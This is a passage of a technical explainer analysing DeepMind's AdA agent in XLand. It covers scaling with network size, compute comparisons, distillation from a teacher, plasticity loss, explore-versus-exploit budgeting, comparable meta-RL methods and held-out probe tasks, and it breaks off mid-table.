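with $c$ and $\alpha$ constant. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, for example, a tenfold increase in size would halve the shortfall.

The paper describes the range of sizes as three orders of magnitude, but 265 million parameters is only 44 times 6 million, which is less than two orders of magnitude. Over so short a range, several other smooth curves would fit the seven points about as well as a power law. The line also bends a little. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this is because training had slowed but not converged, and because all the agents had the same small teacher, whatever their size.

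The shape of the curve also depends on the choice of axes, which measure shortfall from a score of 1, the fine-tuned agent's level, as if it were the maximum. If better play is possible, the true shortfall is larger than the plotted one, and the same scores would give a different curve. The experiment is therefore good evidence that larger networks did better within the tested range, but it gives little basis for predicting how a network with billions of parameters would do.

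### What happens when computation is equal

Giving every network 75 billion steps favours the large ones, because each of their steps requires more computation. Bauer and colleagues therefore also compared the agents at equal computation, counting either learning and acting together or learning alone. Acting covers the play that produces training data and the play that tests new tasks for the curriculum. The table shows how many steps each network gets.

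| Transformer parameters | Equal steps | Equal total computation | Equal learning computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6M | 75 billion | 97 billion | 92 billion |
| 23M | 75 billion | 44 billion | 76 billion |
| 42M | 75 billion | 27 billion | 65 billion |
| 57M | 75 billion | 23 billion | 58 billion |
| 75M | 75 billion | 18 billion | 51 billion |
| 169M | 75 billion | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| 265M | 75 billion | 5 billion | 23 billion |
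| **Result** | Larger is better | Best near 57M | Larger is better, by less |

At equal total computation, performance peaks near 57 million parameters and falls for larger networks. But the largest network gets only 5 billion training steps, and it spends 4 billion of them imitating a teacher less than a tenth of its size, leaving only 1 billion to learn without it. The best size would probably be larger with a bigger budget, so the 57 million figure applies to this budget and software, not to XLand in general.

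From the smallest network to the largest, the compute needed to choose one action rises 37-fold, while the compute needed to learn from one step rises only about fourfold. Bauer and colleagues suspect that their chips run the Transformer less efficiently when it acts, processing a single step at a time, than when it learns from sequences of 80 steps.

The published dimensions of the network point to a more specific cause. The network has to turn every cached input into a key and a value before it can attend to it. In the largest network this means multiplying 300 inputs in each of six layers by two matrices of 1,920 by 1,920 numbers. At two operations per multiplication, that comes to

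$$300 \times 6 \times 2 \times 2 \times 1920^2 \approx 26.5 \text{ billion}$$

operations, and DeepMind's estimate for choosing one action is 27.4 billion. So nearly all the cost of acting seems to come from recomputing keys and values that were almost the same one step earlier. In learning, the network does this work once per 80 steps. If the program stored the keys and values instead, acting would become cheap, and the comparison at equal total computation would look much more like the one that counts learning alone. In that comparison, larger networks still did better, although the gain was smaller than at equal numbers of steps.

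### More tasks

To test the effect of task variety, the DeepMind team trained agents on two pools of tasks. The small pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks. The large pool was the standard one of 25 billion tasks, with ten times as many games and more than twelve times as many worlds. On each pool, the team trained one agent with a 23-million-parameter Transformer and one with a 75-million-parameter Transformer, for 25 billion steps each.

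Agents trained on the large task pool did better on the test tasks, particularly at the 20th percentile, and the larger network benefited more. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that large networks are prone to overfitting a small pool, learning things that are true of the training tasks but not of new ones.

An agent could overfit the small pool of 200 million tasks because the same games and worlds recurred across them. No agent in this experiment could have trained on more than a small fraction of the tasks themselves. No-op filtering keeps each selected task for at least 30 trials, so even if every trial had been the shortest possible, 25 billion steps would cover about 11 million tasks. With the small pool, a game could therefore appear in up to 220 different tasks on average, and a world in up to 2,800. With the large pool, the figures are 22 and 220.

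An agent that has met a game many times may recognise it from the goal and the visible rules, and recall the hidden rules from its weights. It could then skip experimenting during training, but this would fail on the test tasks, whose games are all new. Training on more games would make recall less useful and experimentation more useful. A larger network can memorise more games, which would explain why it gained more from the larger pool. The published results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the number of worlds grew along with the number of games, and the agents may instead have overfitted to particular terrain. Varying the two separately would have distinguished between these explanations.

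### The empty room

Another experiment kept the number of tasks about the same but varied their complexity. Some agents trained in 4,000 varied worlds, while others trained only in an empty room, with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects to make up for the missing worlds. Both groups had 50,000 games, with the same kinds of goals, rules and objects. The Transformers ranged from 6 million to 75 million parameters, and the team tested each group after 23 billion steps on new tasks of the kind it had trained on.

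Scores rose with model size all the way to 75 million parameters in the varied worlds, but in the empty room they rose up to 42 million and then fell. Bauer and colleagues conclude that an overly simple task space can limit the benefit of size, even when it contains many tasks.

Large networks had no advantage in the empty room, which suggests that much of the benefit of size in ordinary XLand comes from finding the way, recognising places and remembering where objects are. The empty room has no ramps, plateaus or blocked views, but it still has hidden rules and dead ends, so a player has as much to discover about the objects there as anywhere else. If large networks were mainly better at experimenting, one would expect them to keep some advantage there.

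However, the two groups had different teachers, a serious flaw that Bauer and colleagues acknowledge. The agents in varied worlds learned from the same teacher as in the experiment on network size. The agents in the empty room learned from the last of more than six generations of agents, each distilled from the one before, starting with agents from the original XLand. Such a highly developed teacher may have left the larger students less room to improve. The decline also rests on just two network sizes, with one run each, and the two groups' scores come from different tests, so the result is only suggestive.

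### Learning from a teacher

AdA imitates its teacher, which trained by the same method, for the first 4 billion steps. This form of distillation is called kickstarting. AdA controls the avatar itself during this period. The teacher receives the same history of observations, and at each step the program records the probabilities with which the teacher would have chosen each action. An additional loss pulls AdA's probabilities towards them:

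$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}^t = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi_0^{t+i} \,\|\, \hat\pi_i^t\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Here $\tilde\pi_0^{t+i}$ denotes the teacher's action probabilities at step $t+i$, and $\hat\pi_i^t$ denotes the probabilities that AdA's learned model predicts for that step from step $t$. The sum runs over the current step and the next four, as in the policy loss described earlier.

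Suppose there are only two actions, grabbing an object and leaving it, and the teacher would grab with probability 0.8. If AdA would grab with probability 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 log 2 − 0.2 log 3, or about 0.33. If AdA would grab with probability 0.01, the divergence is about 3.2. The loss is therefore large when AdA gives a very low probability to an action the teacher often takes, and zero when their probabilities match.

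Because AdA chooses its own actions during distillation, it receives the teacher's guidance in the situations it reaches, including those a competent player would avoid. If AdA reaches a dead end, it learns what the teacher would do next, which a recording of the teacher's own play might never show.

### Large networks needed the head start

To see how much the teacher mattered, Bauer and colleagues trained two-player agents with 23 million and 265 million Transformer parameters, each with and without kickstarting. Each agent trained for 22 billion steps. The large network did much worse than the small one without a teacher, but clearly overtook it with a 23-million-parameter teacher.

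Larger networks did better when all the agents had a teacher, but this result can reverse without one. The large network may have failed permanently, or it may have started slowly and might have caught up in a longer run. The two-player AdA trained for 70 billion steps, more than three times as long as the large network did.

The comparison also doesn't count the teacher's 22 billion steps of training, which gave the kickstarted agents the benefit of twice as much experience as the others. In a further experiment, the team trained a 23-million-parameter agent from scratch and used a snapshot of it after 25 billion steps as the teacher of a new agent with an identical network, while the original agent continued training. Even when Bauer and colleagues counted the first 25 billion steps as part of the student's experience, the student did much better than the original, especially at the 20th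 percentile. A third agent, distilled from the second after another 25 billion steps, improved on the second by a smaller margin.

This result is striking because the student had the same number of parameters and the same total experience as the original agent, and its teacher was an earlier version of that agent. Training fresh weights with a good teacher worked better than continuing to train the original.

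### Why a fresh network might learn better

Bauer and colleagues speculate that agents form bad internal representations early in training and that distillation lets the student avoid them. They cite *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), which describes how agents tend to overfit their first experiences, with lasting harm to later learning.

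In one experiment, Nikishin and colleagues let an agent that controls a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone. The agent never recovered, even after training normally on almost a million new steps. In another experiment, they trained an agent with nine updates for every step it took, and it performed badly. A new network that started with the failed agent's data soon approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data was good enough but the old network could no longer learn from it.

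Their remedy was to periodically reset part or all of the network while keeping the stored data. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's average from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. Distillation is broadly similar, but it keeps the knowledge in the teacher rather than in stored data.

The comparison is limited because AdA can't have reused its data nearly as much as the agents that resets helped most. Resets brought gains of more than 100% for agents making 32 updates per step, but AdA's published computing budgets imply that it took at least as many steps as it learned from.

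A closer precedent is *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020), whose agents kept no store of old data. Igl and colleagues periodically distilled the agent into a new network of the same design, which then replaced it. This improved scores on unseen levels of several video games. In one game, scores on the training levels stayed the same, so only generalisation had improved.

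Igl and colleagues studied the effect in a simpler setting, image classification. When part of the early training data was missing or wrongly labelled, networks later classified the corrected training images almost perfectly but remained less accurate on new ones. A fresh network trained only to copy such a network's answers on the training images recovered the lost accuracy. The researchers propose that networks keep features they learned early, called legacy features, if these are useful enough, even when better ones exist. In support of this, they found that moderately useful early features did considerable damage, while nearly useless ones did little.

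AdA's training seems likely to produce legacy features. Its curriculum begins with simple tasks with few production rules, and what AdA learns from them remains useful, though incomplete, when the tasks become harder. A student that starts with a competent teacher can skip some of that early training. But Igl and colleagues also point out that distilling a network into an identical one can improve accuracy even when the training data never change, perhaps because a teacher's graded probabilities are easier to learn from than right answers alone. DeepMind also added regularisation, a penalty on large weights, when distilling the student. Either effect could account for some of the student's lead.

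Researchers now mostly discuss these problems as loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less than it would improve a new network, and describes the precise cause as unknown. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the field has moved away from explaining the problem by overfitting to early data and towards properties measurable inside the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding, growing weights and a shrinking variety of features. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes from theory and focuses on one, the weakening of the gradients used to adjust the weights.

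Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity directly in agents that learned three simulated movement tasks with noisy observations or actions. At intervals, they gave the network slightly altered versions of its own outputs as targets and measured how much of the error it could remove in a fixed number of updates. Plasticity fell most early in training, when AdA has its teacher. In the hardest noisy conditions, though, agents failed mainly because their value estimates diverged. Something similar might have happened to DeepMind's large network when it trained without a teacher, since a teacher would keep the policy sensible while the value estimates settled.

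*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports no measurements of this kind, so bad early representations remain a plausible guess. A test like Bordne and Biedenkapp's on the 25-billion-step snapshot would show whether that network had become harder to train. Distilling the snapshot into a copy that starts with the old weights would also help. If the copy improved as much as the fresh network did, the old representations could not have been the problem.

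### Does the student inherit a way of exploring?

Distillation could in principle pass on an exploration strategy, because the teacher's probabilities depend on the whole history of the episode, including earlier trials. If the teacher tends to try an untouched object after a failure, its probabilities will favour that object, and the student lowers its loss by matching those probabilities. Similarly, a teacher that is equally likely to go to either of two untried spheres trains its student to be equally likely to go to either.

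But the student may also simply learn basic skills from its teacher, such as walking, aiming and picking things up. It would then reach goals by accident much more often than a beginner does, and reward over repeated trials could teach it to explore on its own. Nikishin and colleagues observed a related effect in a task with rare rewards. An agent without resets made no progress, although it had reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts, while agents with resets learned to play almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that resets had solved an optimisation problem rather than an exploration problem.

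Exploration can develop without a teacher. The first teachers trained from scratch, and so did the agents in the comparison of memory designs, where the Transformer-XL agent learned to improve over repeated trials. Distillation therefore improved an ability that the small network could learn from training alone. The evidence doesn't show whether the large network could eventually have learned it without distillation.

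Three measurements would help to settle what the student inherits. The first is the student's score by trial number immediately after the 4 billion steps, before it has had long to learn alone. If the score already rose steeply from trial to trial, the student had probably learned to adapt from the teacher. The second is how well students learn to adapt when their teacher is the agent trained only on single trials. If they did as well as AdA, a good starting point would be enough to explain the benefit of distillation. The third is the order in which teacher and student try objects. If students shared a teacher's arbitrary preference, such as starting with the objects on its left, more often than agents trained from scratch did, that would be direct evidence of an inherited search habit.

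### Limits that all the comparisons share

Each of these results, like those on memory and curricula, comes from a single training run per condition. In the check with five runs of one agent, the standard deviation was at most 0.04 for the median score and 0.02 for the 20th percentile. Bauer and colleagues note that the differences in their comparisons are considerably larger.

The check suggests that large differences between runs are not just chance. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of nearly 0.06, so a gap of 0.1 in median scores could be luck. The five runs also used the 23-million-parameter Transformer with its usual training. Networks ten times as large may vary more, particularly when trained without a teacher, which is when training is most likely to go wrong.

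The experiments also used different settings:

| Comparison | Transformer parameters | Task pool | Curriculum | Teacher | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 6M to 265M | 25 billion | No-op filtering | Same for all | 75 billion |
| Number of tasks | 23M and 75M | 200 million or 25 billion | No-op filtering | Same for all | 25 billion |
| Terrain | 6M to 75M | 200 million or 250 million | No-op filtering | Different for each terrain | 23 billion |
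| Kickstarting | 23M and 265M | One- and two-player tasks | PLR | With or without | 22 billion |
| Single-player AdA | 169M | 25 billion | PLR | Yes | 100 billion |

Bauer and colleagues warn readers against comparing results from different experiments. For example, a gain of 0.1 from a larger task pool and a gain of 0.2 from a larger network would not show that network size matters twice as much, because the two gains would come from agents trained differently. None of the comparisons used exactly the same settings as the main AdA agent.

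Even if the experiments had used identical settings, the gains would not add up to AdA's total improvement. A larger network hurt performance without a teacher but improved it with one. The benefit of size was greater with more tasks and may have disappeared in an empty room. Because the effect of one ingredient depends so heavily on another, no single number describes its contribution. Measuring the interactions would require training agents several times for each of many combinations of network size, task pool, terrain and teacher, and a single run of the main AdA took weeks.

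## Does the agent explore first and exploit later?

AdA's scores rise over repeated trials, and a longer memory, a larger network and a good teacher make them rise further. Concluding from this that AdA explores and stops exploring at the right times would mix two claims, one about order and one about budgeting. The first is that AdA tries things out until it finds a solution, and then carries out the solution more efficiently. The second is that AdA adjusts to the number of trials remaining, and gives up reward early on if it has enough trials left to benefit from what it learns.

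The claim that exploration comes before exploitation has reasonable support. AdA behaved this way in "Wrong pair disappears", and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the same progression on many other probe tasks. But an agent can show this order without planning around how many trials remain. One that always does whatever seems most likely to bring reward soon will try new pairs of objects until one works, then go back to that pair. It would do the same with one trial left as with ten. AdA does try out combinations in single-trial episodes, where there is no later trial in which to use a discovery.

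### One trial compared with eight

In the appendix of the DeepMind paper, Bauer and colleagues compared AdA's first-trial scores on the held-out test tasks in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. AdA's memory is empty at the start of both, and the only systematic difference is in the inputs for the number of trials remaining and the episode's length. If AdA explored more when it had more trials, it should score lower in the first of eight trials than in a single trial.

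In trial 1, with seven more trials to come, AdA earns about as much as the agent that DeepMind trained only on one-trial episodes, which had no reason to prepare for later trials. The two agents' scores are almost identical at every percentile.

Bauer and colleagues offer two explanations. Ignoring the number of trials may be the best policy in XLand 2.0, or it may be a limitation of the training, which did not directly encourage AdA to give up early reward for information. They add that the training may have discouraged this, because AdA learns from the rewards in every trial, not only the last, and discounts later rewards.

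AdA could behave differently and still get the same score, though. Suppose it triggers a dead end 10 seconds into a 40-second trial and can't earn any more reward until the reset. What it does next makes no difference in a one-trial episode, but in an eight-trial episode it could spend the other 30 seconds testing pairs of objects for later use and still score zero for the trial. A player can also explore after a success without losing any reward. For example, if its goal is to hold a black cube, it can carry the cube around while inspecting the rest of the world.

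Bauer and colleagues compare the two conditions percentile by percentile, not task by task. This could also hide differences, because lower scores on some tasks could cancel out higher scores on others. And AdA never trained on episodes of eight trials, so it may have had little practice with the input for "more than five" remaining trials. Comparing one trial with four would avoid this problem. A better test would count how many new pairs AdA tries after a dead end, with and without further trials to come, because this would measure exploration directly.

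### When the number of trials should matter

A simple example shows what budgeting would look like. In each trial, a player can take a safe action that gives a reward of 5, or use the trial to try an unknown action. The unknown action gives no reward in that trial but has a one-half chance of revealing a method that gives 10 in every later trial. If it reveals nothing, the player goes back to the safe action. After exploring, the player's expected reward is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 per trial. Over an episode of *k* trials, the expected total is 7.5(*k* − 1) if the player explores in trial 1 and 5*k* if it never explores.

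| Trials in the episode | Explore in trial 1 | Never explore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 8 | 52.5 | 40 |

The two plans earn the same over three trials, and exploring earns more over four or more. A Bayes-adaptive agent would therefore earn 5 in trial 1 if it had only one trial, and nothing in trial 1 if it had eight. A comparison like DeepMind's would show this difference. An agent that ignored the number of trials would do the same thing in both cases, so it would earn 5 less than the better plan in the one-trial episode or 12.5 less in the eight-trial one.

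The example also helps to assess the suspicion that AdA's training discouraged exploration. If only the last trial counted, exploring would already win at two trials, by 7.5 to 5. Counting every trial delays the point at which exploring pays, but doesn't remove it. (DeepMind trained AdA on the reward from all trials but scored it on the last one, so a policy that was ideal for training could still be too cautious for the test.)

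Discounting can have a much larger effect. Let $\delta$ be the factor by which a reward shrinks when it arrives one trial later. Exploring is then better if

$$7.5\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^{k-1}) > 5\,(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{k-1}).$$

This requires $\delta$ to be greater than 2/3, however long the episode. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 per step, $\delta$ would be about 0.47 for the shortest trials and 0.05 for the longest, so exploring would not be worthwhile in this example with any number of trials. To make it worthwhile, the average reward after exploring would have to be more than twice the safe reward for the shortest trials and about twenty times the safe reward for the longest. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, exploring would be worthwhile in episodes of at least four of the shortest trials or six of the longest.

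If discounting is steep enough, both explanations from Bauer and colleagues could be right. AdA might then be acting optimally under its training objective while skipping exploration that would increase its total reward.

### Why XLand rarely poses this choice

The player in the example has a safe 5 to give up. In most XLand tasks that require experimenting, a player has nothing to give up before its first success, because XLand gives no reward for partial progress. For example, in the probe task "Two doors", the goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the player has time to reach only one of them per trial. Going to one of them is the only way to earn reward in that trial, and it also shows the player where the goal object is. An agent that seeks only reward will therefore explore. This also explains how AdA could learn to explore even with heavy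 discounting.

Even then, seeking reward and seeking information can call for different actions. Climbing a plateau to look around may earn little reward in the current trial but help in the next. The conflict is sharper after the first success, when the player can either repeat a route that works or look for a faster one. But because XLand's generator builds only one chain of rules that leads to the goal, a generated task will seldom contain a second recipe for the goal object, although there may be a shorter path through the terrain. In tasks like "Don't act", the player can lose reward from the start but has no better strategy to discover.

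One hand-written probe task is much closer to the example. In "Crafting tree, hidden shortcut", the player can see a complete set of rules for making the goal object, and one additional, hidden rule allows a faster solution. A player with a single trial should follow the visible rules, but a player with eight may benefit from using part of the first trial to look for something better. AdA's first-trial scores on this task would be a more sensitive test of budgeting than its scores on 1,000 generated tasks, few of which reward budgeting.

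The DeepMind experiment therefore gives no sign that AdA budgets its exploration, but it is only weak evidence that AdA couldn't learn to, because even an agent that budgeted perfectly might have shown almost no difference on these tasks.

### Ignoring the reward from early trials

Other researchers have developed training methods for tasks where exploring does cost reward. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a small change to RL², the scheme that AdA follows. In their version, E-RL², the designer sets aside some trials of each episode for exploring. The network still observes the rewards in those trials, but the program counts them as zero when it updates the weights. An action in an exploring trial can gain credit only through reward in later trials:

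$$R_i = \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^j\, r_j\, \chi_j,$$

where $\chi_j$ is 0 if step $j$ belongs to an exploring trial and 1 otherwise.

Stadie and colleagues tested the method in Krazy World, a grid world whose rules change from task to task. Some squares give reward, some kill the agent, some are slippery and some open only with a key, and the agent has to learn what each colour means. On 64 new worlds, E-RL² had the best final results of the four methods tested, though its results varied widely early in training. RL² did comparatively badly, and the researchers saw that it found a single goal square and then explored no further. E-RL² also did better than RL² in 20-by-20 mazes.

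In the example, E-RL² with one exploring trial would always choose the unknown action in trial 1, because the safe 5 no longer counts. This is the right choice in an episode of eight trials, but in an episode of two it brings a total of 7.5 instead of 10. The designer therefore has to decide in advance how much exploring is worthwhile. The network must also work out which early action made a later success possible. Stadie and colleagues introduced a related method, E-MAML, at the same time as E-RL². *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that later analysis found this kind of difficulty in E-MAML, which explored better than its predecessor but struggled to assign credit to individual actions.

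### Learning what is worth finding out

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot cook gains nothing by finding the ingredients in a new kitchen until it can cook with them, and it can't practise cooking until it finds them. If it explores well early in training but then cooks badly, it gets a low reward and learns not to explore that way again.

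Their method, DREAM, avoids this by giving each training problem an identification number, which the agent receives only during training. DREAM first teaches a policy to solve the problem from the number alone. The cook can learn where the ingredients are in kitchen 12 without searching for them. A penalty on how much information the policy takes from the number makes it keep what the task requires, such as where the flour is, and ignore the rest, such as the colour of the walls. DREAM then trains a separate exploration policy to gather the information that the first policy kept. In a new kitchen, the agent explores for one trial, and in later trials it uses what it found.

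Liu and colleagues prove that optimising these two objectives leads to optimal exploration and exploitation, given expressive enough networks and enough training data. In a simple theoretical example, joint training needs more samples than DREAM by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Across three small benchmarks and a 3D navigation task with rare rewards, DREAM obtained 90% more reward than earlier methods, including E-RL².

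DREAM would be hard to apply directly to AdA. A task's number is useful to the agent only if the agent has met that task before, and AdA trained on only a small fraction of its 25 billion tasks. The simulator does know the hidden rules of every task, so a description of those rules could perhaps replace the number. But DREAM also gives the agent a whole trial for exploring, even if the task doesn't need one, so it doesn't determine how much exploration to budget for each task.

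### Two policies and a search for the switching point

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, study tasks where an agent must give up reward to explore. Exploring is then worthwhile only if the agent reliably uses what it finds, which an untrained agent doesn't do.

The safe-or-unknown example can show how this becomes a trap. Suppose an agent discovers the better method but uses it in only a fraction *q* of the later trials, and plays safe in the others. Exploring then yields (5 + 2.5*q*)(*k* − 1), which exceeds the 5*k* from always playing safe only if *q*(*k* − 1) is greater than 2. This requires *q* to be above 29% with eight trials and above 67% with four. Below that level, exploring lowers the total reward, so training makes the agent explore less. The agent then makes fewer discoveries and has less opportunity to learn to use them.

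Norman and Clune's First-Explore trains an explore policy and an exploit policy, which share most of one Transformer. The explore policy plays a trial, and then the exploit policy plays one with all the exploration so far in memory. If the exploit trial earns more reward than any before it, the explore policy learns to imitate the trial it just played. If the exploit trial at least equals the previous best, the exploit policy learns to imitate that exploit trial. The explore policy can therefore lose reward, as long as the next exploit trial benefits. After training, the program tests how many explore trials at the start of an episode give the highest total reward, and uses that number from then on.

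Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with RL² and two of its successors. VariBAD estimates which task it is facing and bases its actions on that estimate. HyperX adds a bonus for novelty that fades to zero during training. The researchers used three kinds of task:

- *Bandit.* The agent has 100 pulls on ten arms. One arm always pays 0.5, and the average payouts of the others vary around zero.
- *Dark treasure room.* The agent moves through a 9-by-9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. Eight hidden objects are worth between −4 and 2 each. The agent has ten trials of nine steps.
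- *Ray Maze.* The agent can see three goal locations in a maze, but not what they are worth. Each has a 30% chance of paying 1 and otherwise costs 1. The agent can visit one location per trial and has four trials.

In the treasure room, a newly found object gives an average reward of −1, and a third of the objects are worth going back to, for an average reward of 1 per visit. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if more than three trials remain in which to go back. In Ray Maze, trying a new location with *n* trials left after the current one is worth −0.4 + 0.3*n*, which is 0.5 in trial 1, 0.2 in trial 2 and −0.1 in trial 3. A player who has found nothing good after two trials should therefore stop looking. XLand seldom requires players to decide whether enough trials remain to justify exploring.

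The table gives the average total reward, with easier versions of two tasks in which exploring costs nothing:

| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure room, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure room, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
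| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the harder bandit, four of the five RL² agents learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total of exactly 50. In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot and never visit a goal. First-Explore came fairly close to the best possible average in the maze, which is at most 0.64. Norman and Clune trained First-Explore for much longer than the other methods on the treasure room and the maze, but they report that the others had stopped improving and that training HyperX ten times as long in the treasure room made no difference.

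First-Explore also outperformed its rivals on the easier versions, and it was trained differently, so some of its lead doesn't come from giving up reward. RL²'s results are better evidence, because its total reward halved when the safe arm's reward rose from 0 to 0.5, even though that change made more reward available. Still, training on total reward doesn't always prevent an agent from giving up reward to explore. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to pull the informative arm in their eleven-armed bandit, where the sacrifice was so small compared with the later gain that even clumsy use of the information would have increased total reward.

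First-Explore also has limits. It explores for the same number of trials in every task, even if the first trial reveals everything. It trains each explore trial to help only the next exploit trial, so it may not learn a search that takes several trials. And because the explore policy ignores the reward it loses, penalties for dangerous actions have little effect on its behavior. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot trying a new recipe in someone's home.

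### Would AdA fall into the same trap?

Norman and Clune, who did not test AdA themselves, suggest that it may struggle to give up reward. They say its developers noted that it always maximised the reward of the current trial, but Bauer and colleagues report only that first-trial scores were the same and that the reason is unclear.

AdA's training might protect it from part of the problem, which arises when an agent explores before it can reliably use what it finds. AdA can learn to return to what worked in tasks where exploring loses no reward, and it starts by imitating a teacher that has already trained on such tasks. If it then met tasks with a safe option, its *q* might be high enough from the start for exploring to earn more reward than the safe option. Steep discounting would remain an obstacle. Training AdA on tasks with a slow visible recipe and a fast hidden one, at several discount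 factors, would show whether it can learn to divide its time between exploring and exploiting when it has a reason to.

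## How far from its training tasks does the strategy carry?

AdA improves over repeated trials on most tasks outside its training pool, whether or not it budgets its exploration. How much this reveals about its strategy depends on how much those tasks differ from its training tasks. A task can be new because it combines rules that AdA has never seen together, or because it requires a kind of solution that AdA has never used.

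### What "held out" means

Bauer and colleagues rejected any game (a combination of goal and production rules) that was already in the training pool, for both the probe tasks and the generated test tasks. The generated test tasks also had new terrain.

This check catches only exact duplicates. A training game with one purple cube changed to black would count as new unless it matched another training game.

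Most of the goals are familiar, as are the shapes, colours and types of rule. A goal uses one of four relations, which may be negated, between two things, each of which can be the player or any of 12 kinds of object. This allows at most 4 × 2 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 goals, some of them meaningless. The pool has 500,000 games, an average of at least about 370 per goal. In a typical test task, AdA has therefore probably seen the goal before, and only the way to achieve it is new.

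Some probe tasks pass the check trivially. The generator gave every training game at least one production rule, and "Navigation: find the cube" has none, so it can't be in the pool, even though walking to an object is part of almost everything AdA does.

A more useful way to judge distance is to ask what a player would have to do differently from before:

| What is new | Example | Closest match in training |
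|---|---|---|
| Which objects to combine | "Wrong pair disappears" | Most games with hidden rules |
| The length of the chain | "Crafting pyramid", with seven rules | Chains of one to four rules |
| An ordinary action ruins the task | "Push, don't lift" | Dead ends that affect particular objects |
| One object has to move another | "Spacer tool" | Extremely rare situations |

The generated test tasks all belong in the first row because the same program made both them and the training tasks. The evidence for that row is strong, since AdA improved on more than 80% of these test tasks. The other rows contain only hand-written probe tasks, with one or a few in each.

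### A chain of seven rules

In "Crafting pyramid", the player has to trigger seven hidden rules to merge eight objects into one, and only the last rule brings a reward. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer and colleagues comment that this seems easy for people but is hard for agents, because an agent has to work out which early actions led to a much later reward.

The task seems easy to people because they get plenty of feedback besides reward. Suppose that each rule applies to one pair of objects and that wrong pairs do nothing. A player who tries the first object with each of the others will find its partner after at most six failures. Finding the next two pairs takes at most four and two failures, and the last two objects must belong together. Pairing up the four products takes at most two more failures. The player therefore needs at most 14 failed and seven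 successful combinations, provided they recognise each new object as progress. A player who learned only from reward would learn nothing from a trial that ended after the sixth rule.

AdA may recognise this kind of progress, because making the right new object in training often led to reward soon afterwards, so its value estimate can rise when such an object appears. But the first step of a generated chain was never more than three steps from the end, and here it is six steps away. There is also little time to search, since a trial lasts at most 40 seconds and the seven correct combinations alone would take 35 if each took five seconds. The player would have to search over several trials and repeat the correct combinations it had already found in each one.

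Bauer and colleagues plot AdA's reward on this task together with the other 29, but they don't discuss the result. Their clearest reported success with a long chain is on the five-rule task "Small workstation, all rules visible". AdA can therefore carry out a longer chain than those the generator built, at least when it can see the rules, but this success doesn't show that it can discover one.

### When carrying doesn't work

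In most XLand tasks with hidden rules, the player can search by carrying each object in turn to the others. This fails in "Push, don't lift", where two hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, so the player has to push the cubes with the avatar's body instead. A second version adds many distractors, which make the search much harder for a player who doesn't focus on the objects named in the goal.

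AdA may have met part of this problem in training. Lifting an object can trigger a production rule, so a generated task could also have a dead end that the player reaches by picking up the wrong object. But other objects would usually still be safe to carry, and the vast majority of training tasks require lifting, so AdA has had little practice in treating carrying itself as the mistake. Bauer and colleagues describe the task as needing "lateral thinking", but report AdA's result only in the plot of all 30 tasks, without comment.

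In "Spacer tool", the task that people could solve but AdA could not, the player also can't push the two objects with its body. Lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third object.

"Transform to transport" has the same restrictions but a different solution. Some of its rules turn one of the two objects into something safe to carry, and then back into the original. In a generated chain, the player makes an object because the next rule or the goal requires it. In this task, the player has to give up an object it already has, carry the substitute to the right place and recover the original there.

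The fine-tuned agent also failed at "Spacer tool" and "Transform to transport", despite its extra training on the probe tasks. That training took slightly less than half a billion steps, which is at most about 17 million for each of the 30 tasks if shared evenly, or roughly 55,000 of the longest trials. The agent probably never found a solution to either task, and so had no reward to learn from. Since ordinary reinforcement learning that changed the weights also failed on these tasks, AdA's failure on them is not specific to learning from memory.

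### Showing AdA the solution

If AdA fails at a task only because it can't find the solution, a demonstration should help. Bauer and colleagues tested this by having the fine-tuned agent control the avatar in the first trial, as a teacher. AdA received the observations as usual, so the teacher's play went into its memory. AdA then played the remaining trials. For comparison, another copy of AdA played every trial itself.

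On the median probe task, AdA did better with a demonstration than without one at every number of trials. It did worse than the teacher, though, and its score fell as soon as it took over in trial 2. The demonstration reduced its score on only one of the 30 tasks, but how much it helped varied widely:

| Probe task | What the solution involves | AdA after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
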